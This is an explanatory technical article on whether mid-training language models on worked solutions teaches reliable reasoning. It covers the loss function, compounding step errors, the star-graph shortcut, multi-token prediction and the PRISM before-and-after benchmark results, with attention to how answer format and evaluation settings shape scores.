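# Does Mid-Training on Step-by-Step Solutions Make Language Models Reason Reliably?

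## What mid-training is and what would count as reliable reasoning

Mid-training is the stage of building a large language model that comes after pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large and varied body of text, and before post-training, in which developers tune the model to follow instructions and answer questions. Mid-training uses less data than pre-training, and the data is more carefully selected. Increasingly, it consists of step-by-step solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Scores on reasoning tests often rise sharply after such training. Researchers disagree about whether the models have learned to reason from one step to the next or have mostly learned to imitate how such reasoning is written. Part of the disagreement is over the term "reliable reasoning", which can mean several things, each of which needs its own test.

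### Next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training an algorithm runs the model over real text and adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. What the algorithm reduces is the cross-entropy loss. In the notation of *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), slightly simplified, it is

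$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i} \log p_\theta\left(x^{(i)}_k \mid x^{(i)}_{<k}\right)$$

Here N is the number of texts, K_i is the number of tokens in text i, x_k is the token at position k, x_{<k} is all the tokens before it, and θ is the model's parameters. A token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

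The final answer in a worked solution of 300 tokens may be a single token, and it has the same weight in the sum as a comma. The formula also doesn't measure whether a statement is true. Suppose a solution contains the line "17 × 6 = 102". A model can give "102" a high probability because it has learned to multiply, or because this line, or many like it, appeared earlier in training. The loss falls by the same amount in both cases, so a falling loss on worked solutions doesn't by itself show what the model has learned.

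### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

Pre-training usually uses by far the most text. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models first on 30 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, then on 5 trillion tokens with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and machine-written text, and then on hundreds of billions of tokens in longer documents. Post-training came next. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows, in which the model writes its own answers and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a reward, here usually for a correct final answer. The intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer are called its trace, or chain of thought.

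A base model is a model before post-training, but in studies that compare a model before and after mid-training, the term means the model before mid-training. That model may already have been trained on worked solutions. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training phase of 1.2 trillion tokens, mostly long reasoning traces, but the developers had also included such traces in every phase of pre-training. Comparing such a model before and after mid-training would measure the effect of adding more worked solutions rather than the effect of introducing them.

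Mid-training has no standard definition. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) define it as an intermediate phase, smaller than pre-training and larger than post-training, that mixes specialised data with some of the general text used in pre-training. They call it continued pre-training if the mix contains no general text. Others use "mid-training" for a planned stage in a model's original production, and "continued pre-training" for adapting a finished model, often someone else's, to a field. Wolfe (2026) describes this usage in *Notes on Midtraining*, but adds that the boundary is unclear and that papers use the terms inconsistently.

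Most mid-training keeps the loss given above and changes only the text, as the definition in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit. The model learns to predict, token by token, solutions written by people or other systems, and is not rewarded for solving problems itself. A minority of methods change the objective. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) rewards a written thought when the token predicted after it is right, and *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate RL stage between pre-training and post-training.

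### The history of a loose word

The word "mid-training" is older than its present use. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (Sellam, Pu and colleagues, 2020) used it for the middle stage in training BLEURT, a Google system that scores machine translations. In that stage the system learned to predict how similar two sentences were, rather than to predict the next token. *RoBLEURT Submission for the WMT2021 Metrics Task* (2022), on a related system, gives "mid-training" as another name for continued pre-training.

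In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) further trained Google's general-purpose PaLM models on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, mixed with a little general text. They named the resulting model Minerva. They called the procedure fine-tuning, but many people would now call it mid-training.

In April 2024, OpenAI used the term in a product announcement, *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), which offered customers "novel mid-training and post-training techniques". A job advertisement for the company's mid-training team, *Research Scientist, Mid-training*, describes the team's work as including activities "classically associated with both pre-training and post-training", which does little to define the term. *OctoThinker* (Wang,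 Zhou and colleagues, 2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, but the April announcement is earlier, and the BLEURT paper is earlier by years.

Developers have since used "mid-training" to mean different things. Tu and colleagues compare three models. For Microsoft's phi-3.5, mid-training meant adding text in more languages and longer documents. For Yi-Lightning, from the Chinese company 01.AI, it meant a controlled shift in the mix of data. For OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, it meant better data and annealing, which gradually lowers the learning rate (the setting for how far each update moves the parameters). A single stage can serve several purposes. The Ling 2.0 mid-training described in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) used the first 150 billion tokens to lengthen the context (the text a model can take in at once) and the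 next 600 billion to train on data rich in reasoning.

More recent papers use the term even more broadly. *TrajLong* (2026) applies it to training on records of AI agents at work, with contexts of 256,000 tokens. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applies it to training on invented blog posts, emails and research papers meant to shape a model's character. That training started from a copy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash that had already gone through some post-training. The dispute about reasoning concerns only the stages rich in worked solutions, but the broad usage still matters because a gain that a developer credits to "mid-training" may come partly from a lower learning rate or a longer context.

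### A right answer from two wrong steps

Most tests of reasoning measure answer accuracy, the share of problems with a correct final answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues marked Minerva's solutions this way, so a solution with faulty steps still counted as correct if its final answer was right.

A shop has 40 lamps. On Monday it sells a quarter of them. On Tuesday it receives 10 more and then sells 6. How many lamps are left? A quarter of 40 is 10, so 30 remain on Monday evening. The delivery brings the number back to 40, and selling 6 leaves 34.

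Suppose a model writes this instead: "A quarter of 40 is 10, and 40 + 10 = 50. The delivery is 10, and 50 − 10 = 40. Then 40 − 6 = 34." The model added the lamps the shop sold and subtracted the lamps that arrived. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel because the delivery happens to equal a quarter of the stock, so the answer earns full marks.

Real models do produce such solutions. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts them into types based on one small model's output. The lamp solution would fall under "numerical coincidence". Another type is the "miracle step", where the correct value appears after a confused derivation that does not lead to it. How common such solutions are depends on the model and the problems. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) tested models specialised in mathematics and found wrong steps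 in about 20% of the solutions with right answers. The share stayed near that level as accuracy rose. These models are old now, so the figure is better evidence that solutions can have right answers and wrong steps than of how often this happens today.

### Four meanings of reliable reasoning

In its weakest sense, "reliable" means high answer accuracy on familiar kinds of problems. We can test this by giving the model new problems of the kind it trained on and counting the right answers. The problems must be new because if they or close copies were in the training data (contamination), the score may reflect memory. The shopkeeping model with its two wrong signs passes this test on the original lamp problem.

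A more demanding sense of reliability is accuracy on problems that are altered or longer than those in training. Such problems are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data in some stated way. Changing the delivery from 10 lamps to 15 exposes the faulty method, which gives 29 when the right answer is 39. Adding days to the story tests whether accuracy holds on longer problems. But a sound method with occasional slips also does worse on long problems. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never corrects itself, finishes 5 steps without error in 90% of cases and 50 steps in only 36%. A fall in accuracy is evidence against a general method only when it is steeper than such slips would produce.

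Some experimenters choose in advance which problems will be unfamiliar to the model. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses puzzles about who lives on which floor. The mid-training data include phrases such as "the person on the highest floor" and references to a named person's best friend, but leave out "the best friend of the person on the highest floor", which requires finding the person and then their friend. Such combinations appear in the later RL training, so the design can show whether skills from mid-training help the model learn them, but not whether it can handle them without that further training.

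"Reliable" can also refer to the steps. In a valid trace, each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and together they lead to what the question asked for. A person or a program can check this line by line. Human annotators did so in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They counted a solution as flawed if it jumped to the answer without essential steps, but they could ignore minor errors that did not affect the result. Stricter annotators would accept fewer of the same traces, so rates of valid traces from different studies are comparable only if the studies used similar rules.

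Finally, a trace is faithful if its steps reflect the computation that led to the answer. Reading the trace cannot establish this, since a model might recall "34" from a similar problem and write a flawless derivation around it. An experimenter can test for it by stopping the model after the line "30 + 10 = 40", changing the 40 to 45 and letting the model continue. If the answer becomes 39, the model used the written total. If the answer is still 34, it probably came from somewhere else, although a model that silently corrected the error would also answer 34.

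Validity and faithfulness are independent. The solution with the two wrong signs is invalid, but it may be faithful if the model really did add where it should have subtracted. A recalled answer presented with an error-free derivation is valid but unfaithful. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to oversee a model by reading its reasoning, though it may not matter to someone who only wants homework answers.

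### One attempt or many

A model that samples its words at random can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so accuracy also depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy.

Suppose two models attempt the same ten problems. The first always solves five of them and never solves the other five, so its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 50%. The second has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 30%, but its expected pass@10 is about 97%, because the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰. If training turned the second model into the first, pass@1 would rise from 30% to 50%, while pass@10 would fall from about 97% to 50%.

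Comparing pass@1 with pass@k helps show what training adds. If pass@1 rises while pass@k for a large k stays the same, the base model could already reach those solutions, and training has made them more frequent. A rise in pass@k itself suggests that the model can solve new problems. This inference is weaker when guesses are likely to be right. Random guessing on a yes/no question gives a pass@4 of 94%, and *CHAMP* (2024), a study of competition mathematics, warns of right answers from wrong reasoning, especially on yes/no questions. Majority voting, in which the model makes k attempts and submits its most frequent answer, is less affected by lucky guesses because wrong answers tend to vary.

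### Skills or patterns

One view is that mid-training teaches a model skills that later training builds on. On this view, a model must learn to carry out the steps to predict worked solutions well across many different problems, and RL can then strengthen that ability. Schneider (2025), in *Generative to Agentic AI*, thinks next-word prediction on step-by-step text can give a model basic reasoning skills. In IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power*, Ashish Agrawal, a contributor to IBM's PRISM study of mid-training, says mid-training "teaches models to reason, not just answer".

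Wang and colleagues gave Meta's small Llama models up to 100 billion tokens of mathematical mid-training and then applied RL. More mid-training led to better results after RL, but the gains often did not show when they tested the model straight after mid-training. This is what one would expect if mid-training prepares a model to learn from RL. However, some of the later improvement may come simply from the model learning to write out its working before answering. In their RL runs without mid-training, a Llama model typically wrote an answer box first and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

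Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why preparation could help. Let J_P be the loss on general text and J_T the loss on the data of post-training. If post-training takes K steps of size η from a starting point θ₀, the rise in J_P, a measure of what the model forgets, obeys

$$\Delta_P \le -\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle\nabla J_P(\theta_k),\nabla J_T(\theta_k)\rangle + L_P\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0)-J_T^{*}\big)$$

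The first term is large when changes that help with the new data hurt performance on general text. The second grows with the gap between the model's starting loss and the lowest possible loss, J_T*, and L_P is a constant that limits how sharply J_P can curve. Mid-training narrows this gap and so can shrink the second term. In their experiments, mid-training did reduce forgetting, which they take as evidence against it being mere memorisation. But the bound holds for any kind of data, including text that teaches the model a house style.

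The same paper can also support the opposing position, that mid-training teaches a format and a stock of familiar solution patterns. Liu and colleagues measured how closely the mid-training data resembled the later task by comparing token frequencies, ignoring order. This crude measure predicted the gains well, with a correlation of 0.869 for their smallest models. The gains were also narrow. In a one-billion-parameter model, mid-training on mathematics cut the loss on school word problems after fine-tuning from 0.942 to 0.851, but left the loss on Python code unchanged at about 2.17. A general skill in multi-step inference might have helped with both. However, these models are small, and loss does not measure how many problems they solved.

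Mid-training teaches format, among other things, and some developers teach it on purpose. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes mid-training data in a fixed template that separates the reasoning from the final answer. Format alone can also change scores. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, compares a model trained repeatedly on the same solutions with one trained on them once. After further training on answers alone, the first model's median response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for the second. The first model's accuracy had dropped largely because it no longer reasoned at length, and a few updates of training on how to reason brought the reasoning back. If a habit can disappear and return this easily, a rise in scores after mid-training might also be partly due to a change of habit.

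Under both positions, the model should get more familiar problems right, so gains on ordinary benchmarks do little to decide between them. If the model has learned real skills, its accuracy should hold up when the lamp problem has new numbers and extra days, apart from the slips that are likely in any long calculation. If it has mainly learned patterns, its accuracy should fall as problems become less like the training data, even when the trace still looks like a solution.

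## What theory says about learning multi-step inference from text

### Compounding errors

A common argument against expecting long reasoning from a next-token predictor is that small errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. A 100-step solution is then free of errors about 37% of the time with p = 0.99, and about 90% of the time with p = 0.999. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a version of this argument in 2023, with tokens in place of steps.

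When a model's per-step accuracy is already high, small gains let it solve much longer problems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that, under the formula, a model with per-step accuracy p succeeds half the time on problems of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999.

In practice errors are not independent, so accuracy over many steps can be lower or higher than it would be if they were. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even on the part of the sum they still had to do. Models that wrote out a chain of thought before answering did not show this effect.

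Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors concentrate in a few important tokens, perhaps 5% to 10% of a text, while the rest are nearly certain to be right. If every token in a 1,000-token solution carried a 1% risk of error, the whole solution would be right 0.004% of the time, compared with about 61% if only 50 tokens carried that risk. The authors also conjecture that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text. This seems doubtful for mathematics, since a calculation with twice as many steps has roughly twice as many places to go wrong. They call their account a synthesis rather than a derivation, and nobody has measured its quantities together on one benchmark.

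A model can also check its steps and retry the ones it rejects. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analyse a simple version of this. Let e₋ be the share of right steps that the model wrongly rejects and e₊ the share of wrong steps that it wrongly accepts. In their set-up, an accepted step is right with probability

$$p' = \frac{p(1-e_-)}{p(1-e_-)+(1-p)e_+}$$

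This is higher than p exactly when e₋ + e₊ is below 1, which only requires checking to be better than guessing. For example, if a model with p = 0.99 rejects a tenth of its correct steps and catches only half of its wrong ones, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 57%.

The theorem allows unlimited retries and holds the error rates fixed, but a model that has misunderstood a rule may approve the same wrong step every time. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that when models checked their own solutions with a single verification call, revision changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Yu and colleagues also trained very small models on multiplication and Sudoku, and found that RL raised scores on familiar problems without reliably reducing checking errors.

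If some setting of a model's parameters matches the process that wrote the data, then with enough examples, next-token training need not make errors grow with length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) therefore suggests that the growth seen in practice comes from architecture, data or optimisation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no setting matches, the trained model's error can exceed the best available model's by a factor that grows in proportion to length, and that no loss summed token by token avoids this. One of its examples is a weak model trained on a stronger model's output, as in some mid-training.

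### A shortcut in the star graph

The compounding argument assumes the model has learned to predict each step well. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task where ordinary training fails to achieve this.

In a star graph, several arms lead out from a central start node. The model receives the edges in random order, the start node, and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from start to goal. If the arms are 5→8→2→9 and 5→3→7→4 and the goal is 4, the answer is 5, 3, 7, 4. Only the step from 5 to 3 requires choosing between arms. After that, the model can find the edge that begins at the current node and copy its other end.

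During training, the model always has the correct answer so far in its input, a practice called teacher forcing. It can therefore predict 7 and 4 by looking up edges, without working out where the path leads. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model predicts the later nodes this way, it can learn to plan only from the first choice. To get that choice right, it must trace the arm back from the goal, and a partly correct procedure doesn't improve its prediction. Under Bachmann and Nagarajan's assumptions, finding the right procedure takes time exponential in the length of the arm.

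The experimenters trained models on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models picked the right arm about as often as random guessing would, which is about half the time when there are two arms. When the experimenters supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The task is easy when the answer runs backwards from the goal, because each node then has only one possible predecessor, and even models trained from scratch solved this version.

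Changing the training text can help where more training on the same text would not. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, kept the ordinary loss but inserted a few later nodes before the first decision in some training examples. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 short arms, accuracy rose to 100% from 50%, 20% and 5% respectively. On graphs with two longer arms, accuracy reached 91%, but only when the model first wrote its own intermediate goal.

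A polished proof, like a path through a star graph, may have its only hard step at the start. It may open with the right substitution without explaining how the writer found it, and the remaining lines are routine. If the analogy holds, worked solutions that include the search for a method should teach more about planning than those that show only the finished solution.

### Predicting several tokens at once

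Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the answer so far and training the model to predict the whole path. This worked on some easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not even fit the training data, and *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that the method was inconsistent. Multi-token prediction is a milder change. The model keeps the correct prefix but predicts the next k tokens from it, using a separate output for each:

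$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = -\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j\left(x_{i+j}\mid x_{\le i}\right)$$

Here T is the length of the text, x_{≤i} is its first i tokens, and p_j is the probability from the j-th output. With k = 1, this is ordinary training. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the extra outputs only during training, so the finished model still wrote one token at a time.

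On star graphs with two arms, predicting one additional token raised accuracy to 100% after 500,000 examples, while ordinary training stayed at 50%. Blocking the shortcut explains only part of the benefit. Huang and colleagues also tested binary trees, where the path branches at every node and looking up the next edge is never enough. Ordinary training began to work there, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. On logic puzzles where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% with seven tokens. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

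Huang and colleagues base their explanation on a two-layer network and a graph with two arms, each with one node between the start and the end. A good solution uses the first layer to attend to the goal and the second to find the edge that ends there, which reveals the node before it. The network can represent this solution under either loss. With two-token prediction, the second target is the goal, which is always at the same place in the prompt, and this target trains the first layer directly. In ordinary training, by contrast, the first layer receives a training signal only through the second layer, which is still untrained. They prove that the early updates in ordinary training push attention away from the goal.

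The proof covers only this small network, with some of its weights fixed, although an eight-layer model showed similar attention patterns. Most mid-training uses the one-token loss, so it lacks this help unless the text itself provides it.

### Reasoning as a path through a graph

Next-token training also has a statistical limit on how far back a model can learn to look. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how strongly tokens correlate at a distance of n tokens, and found that the correlation falls roughly as n^(−β). In a text of D tokens, random noise in such measurements falls as 1/√D. A correlation stands out from the noise only up to a distance of about

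$$n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The measured β was 0.88 for simple stories and 0.94 for Wikipedia articles, which makes n* grow roughly as the square root of D. The experiments reached distances of only a few tens of tokens.

In October 2026, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari applied this estimate to long traces in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. Learning dependencies across 100,000 tokens would take about 10 billion tokens of text on the task, and that much text is rarely available. They conclude that reasoning traces must have further structure that makes them easier to learn.

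Nadgir and colleagues propose a structure in which the next token depends only on the last c tokens. Each possible run of c tokens is then a node in a de Bruijn graph, and adding a token moves the model along an edge to another node. A trace is a path from a start node to an answer node. A model that has learned every edge can follow paths that were not in its training data, while one that depends on the whole preceding text has to match that text against similar texts from training. They treat step-by-step reasoning and pattern recognition as two ends of a spectrum, which runs from depending on a few recent tokens to depending on the whole text.

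A path counts as covered once each of its edges has appeared somewhere in the sample of training traces. If the traces are drawn uniformly at random from all paths, the expected number of samples needed to cover a share 1 − ε of the paths is provably at most E/ε, where E is the number of edges. Rare edges take longer to appear, but few paths contain them, and these two effects cancel in the proof.

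The saving in samples can be huge. With a vocabulary of 20 tokens, c = 2, and two start and two answer nodes, their formulas give a graph with at most 4,200 edges and at least 601 million paths, so 84,000 samples are enough to cover 95% of the paths. Paths of five edges or fewer together include every edge, though the longest path has at least 34. In their experiments with small transformers, the number of samples needed grew almost exactly in line with the number of edges. However, they used a lenient test for whether a model had learned a path, requiring only that it give the path a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely.

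These results depend on the strong assumptions that the last c tokens contain everything that matters and that sampling is uniform. No collection of human- or machine-written solutions is sampled uniformly. The structure must also be visible in the tokens. When Nadgir and colleagues disguised it by relabelling tokens according to their position, the models needed many more samples. E can be enormous too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and c = 10, the same bound on E is far larger than any training set, so the theorem is useful only for tasks whose valid traces occupy a tiny part of the graph.

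A trace can make c smaller by restating the current state of the problem. Researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve equations. The version that wrote out the current equation after every operation got 97.3% of answers right. The version that only listed the operations got 58.7%, barely more than the 56.4% achieved without reasoning, and 16.6% of its right answers followed wrong steps. But restating the equation also made the model more sensitive to errors. When the researchers replaced some of its operations with random ones, it solved fewer problems than the version that only listed operations, because it carried errors forward.

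They also restricted two larger Qwen3 models to the prompt and a window of recent tokens less than 15% as long as the full trace. The models kept over 75% of their accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks. This suggests that much of their reasoning is local, though not quite in the theorem's sense, because the models still had access to the whole prompt at every step.

### Recovering reusable parts

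The graph results treat a step as a transition between pieces of text. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (June 2026) ask when a learner could recover the more abstract parts that make up reasoning traces. They distinguish skills, such as substituting an expression, from routing, which selects the earlier result to apply a skill to.

They prove that the distribution of traces determines these hidden parts, except for their names, under several conditions. Different choices must be distinguishable in the text. After 2(x + 3) = 14, for example, the line x + 3 = 7 shows that the writer divided first, and 2x + 6 = 14 shows that the writer expanded. The context must also leave only a few plausible choices. In 58 + 67, once 8 + 7 has given 15, the writer has to put down 5 and carry 1. A new combination of parts is then safe if training has included a compatible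 example of every local connection between its parts. There is no such guarantee if training never connected two of those parts in a compatible way.

Imitation can fall short because the data often contain only one standard solution per problem. If a skill always appears in the same context, a learner can reproduce the solutions perfectly without separating the skill from that context. Seeing other valid solutions would let the learner tell the two apart.

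RL lets the model produce variations and rewards the ones that work. Suppose a useful choice appears in 10% of a model's attempts, and attempts succeed 60% of the time with it and 20% without it. The choice then appears in 25% of the successful attempts, so training on success makes it more common. This works only if the model makes the choice at least occasionally and the reward favours it. If the choice never appears, RL has nothing to reinforce, so imitation is important for supplying the parts that RL can then separate and recombine. This explanation would also fit the finding by Wang and colleagues that some benefits of mid-training appear only after RL.

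Kong and colleagues tested this with chains of text-editing functions. On familiar combinations of three functions, accuracy was 83% with imitation alone and 98% after adding RL. On new combinations, RL raised accuracy from 22% to 55%, and it also helped on chains longer than those in training. When the imitation data left out four of the functions, accuracy on new combinations after RL was only 36%. The imitation data came from ten attempts at each problem, with the wrong ones removed, so the experiment does not show that imitation was limited by having one standard solution per problem. The theory also does not rule out better imitation, since a model could learn some of the same distinctions from mid-training data with several different solutions to each problem.

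All these theorems concern what a learner could learn from text with certain properties. Real worked solutions may lack those properties, and even when the text contains the necessary information, training may produce a shortcut instead, as it did with the star graph. Finding out whether a particular mid-trained model has learned to carry out the steps therefore requires testing that model.

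## Benchmark scores before and after mid-training on worked solutions

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested mid-training directly by running the same benchmarks on seven base models before and after it. Almost all the reasoning scores rose, many from near zero. But mid-training on worked solutions can change how a model presents its answers as well as what it can work out, and both affect its score.

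### The PRISM recipe

The models have 3 to 24 billion parameters and belong to four families: IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, and Mistral's models. Most are ordinary transformers. Granite-4-H and Nemotron-H also use Mamba layers, which keep a compressed summary of earlier text.

The researchers trained each model on about 27 billion tokens, in passages of up to 8,192 tokens. The data combined web text, worked solutions and chat. The web text covered general topics, mathematics and code, and was included partly to preserve what the models had learned earlier. The worked solutions came from public collections in mathematics, code and science, with a single line break between each question and its solution. From one large collection of code solutions, the researchers kept only those that another model, QwQ, had marked as correct. They prepared one mixture with mathematics alone,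 one with mathematics and code, and one with all three subjects.

Most of the models then went through RL on problems with checkable answers. The reward was mainly for correctness, but it also favoured reasoning placed between two set markers and penalised repetition and failure to stop.

### Scores before and after

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after mid-training on mathematics, code and science, without RL. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME is a harder American school competition. LiveCodeBench runs the programs a model writes to see if they work. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four options.

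| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 (8B) | 26.1 → 81.1 | 0.5 → 37.2 | 2.2 → 10.6 | 22.6 → 29.1 |
| Granite-4 Micro (3B) | 50.4 → 79.4 | 16.1 → 27.2 | 0.2 → 10.9 | 21.6 → 34.3 |
| Granite-4-H Micro (3B) | 30.2 → 82.7 | 7.1 → 33.7 | 0.6 → 15.5 | 20.9 → 32.7 |
| Nemotron-H (8B) | 49.5 → 76.6 | 2.1 → 19.2 | 1.2 → 13.0 | 4.2 → 32.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.7 → 70.7 | 0.0 → 28.9 | 0.0 → 10.2 | 26.9 → 24.1 |
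| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 6.5 → 73.5 | 0.1 → 16.5 | 0.0 → 6.1 | 20.2 → 21.0 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 26.9 → 80.8 | 0.8 → 32.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 22.6 → 22.1 |

Each model made 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. Mistral-7B got none of its 1,920 attempts right before mid-training and about 550 right afterwards, so its pass@64 rose from 0% to at least 29%. Guessing can't explain these results, because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Mid-training may have enabled the model to solve new problems, or the base model may have found some answers but not presented them in a form that the marking program could read. Some correct answers may also have come from memory, although two of the models did about as well on the 2026 AIME, which took place after their training.

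The GPQA results are much weaker. A model that guessed once on each question would usually score between 19% and 31%, and four of the seven models still scored in that range after mid-training.

### Learning to answer in the required form

A base model has learned to continue text, so it may continue a list of options by adding more. One science question asked which process depletes oxygen in water and creates dead zones, with ten options from A to J. The base version of Granite-3.3 added "K: Acid rain" and kept inventing options for more than a thousand tokens before it named the right answer, eutrophication. The mid-trained version added options up to Z, gave the right answer, and then repeated the question and the list until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. The model reasoned about the question and stopped only after RL.

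Failures like these can push a score below what guessing would earn. Nemotron-H scored 4% on GPQA-Diamond, which means it usually failed to give a usable answer, so random guessing would have earned about 21 of the points it later gained. The mathematics-only mixture lowered Granite-3.3's score from 22.6 to 17.3. Training on mathematics shouldn't make a model worse than guessing at science, so it's more likely that the model picked an option less often.

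Runwal and colleagues also used Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public set of tests whose version of GPQA avoids this problem. Under the standard settings, the software compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Guessing scores 0. Granite-3.3's score rose from 6.4 to 7.3 after mid-training on all three subjects. The questions aren't exactly the same as GPQA-Diamond's, but the small rise suggests that much of the 6.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond came from answering in the right form.

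Evaluation settings can affect a score more than training does. After mid-training on all three subjects, Granite-4 Micro scores 34.3 on GPQA-Diamond in the comparison of model families but 25.9 in a comparison of when to apply mid-training. The two entries are probably the same model, since their leaderboard averages are identical. The paper doesn't explain why the GPQA-Diamond scores differ.

In mathematics, the form of an answer includes the working. One problem asked for the number of cars at a dealership where 60% of the cars are hybrids, 40% of the hybrids have only one headlight, and 216 hybrids have both. The base version of Granite-3.3 wrote a short program with the correct equation, 0.6x − 0.24x = 216, whose solution is 600. It couldn't run the program and answered 360, which is the number of hybrids. The mid-trained version reached an equivalent equation, solved it in words and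 checked the result. The base model had set the problem up correctly and gone wrong only at the end, although Runwal and colleagues suggest that it rushed to an answer without reasoning about the steps.

Granite-3.3 gained much less on the leaderboard's MATH test, where it rose from 10.2 to 20.0, than on MATH500, where it rose from 26.1 to 81.1. The leaderboard normally uses only the hardest problems in the collection, which would lower scores both before and after mid-training. Its prompts also include four worked examples, which should help a base model more than one that has already learned to write solutions. The researchers allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens on MATH500 but don't give a limit for the leaderboard. A short limit would lower the mid-trained model's score because that model writes much longer answers.

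Another study gives a rough estimate of how much examples in the prompt can add by themselves. Wang and colleagues tested the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on MATH500 with four worked examples, and it scored 20.8%, compared with 6.5% in PRISM. The 14-point difference is about a fifth of the 67 points that the model gained from mid-training in PRISM. The true share could be larger or smaller, because other settings also differed and four examples may not bring out everything a base model can do.

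Some developers deliberately train models to answer in the format the tests expect. The later fine-tuning of *EngGPT2* included about 31 million tokens built from old AIME problems and the training portions of other benchmarks, to teach "structured, evaluation-compliant answers".

### Two MATH500 results for the same models

Runwal and colleagues tested three of the models on MATH500 again with a different protocol. Under that protocol, Nemotron-H scored lower after mid-training than before.

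| Model | Main protocol | Second protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 26.1 → 81.1 | 16.9 → 75.5 |
| Llama-3.1 | 6.5 → 73.5 | 2.6 → 43.1 |
| Nemotron-H | 49.5 → 76.6 | 66.6 → 61.6 |

The main protocol used 64 attempts per problem and a limit of 32,000 tokens. The second protocol used 200 of the problems, 8 attempts per problem, a limit of 7,680 tokens, a different marking program, and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

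All three mid-trained models did worse under the second protocol, by 6, 30 and 15 points, possibly because of its lower token limit. The median answer was 1,000 to 2,300 tokens long, so the limit would have cut off only unusually long answers, including any that had fallen into a loop. Nemotron-H's base score rose by 17 points, perhaps because the prompt asked for reasoning, but the other two base models didn't benefit. The researchers didn't change one setting at a time, so the cause is uncertain.

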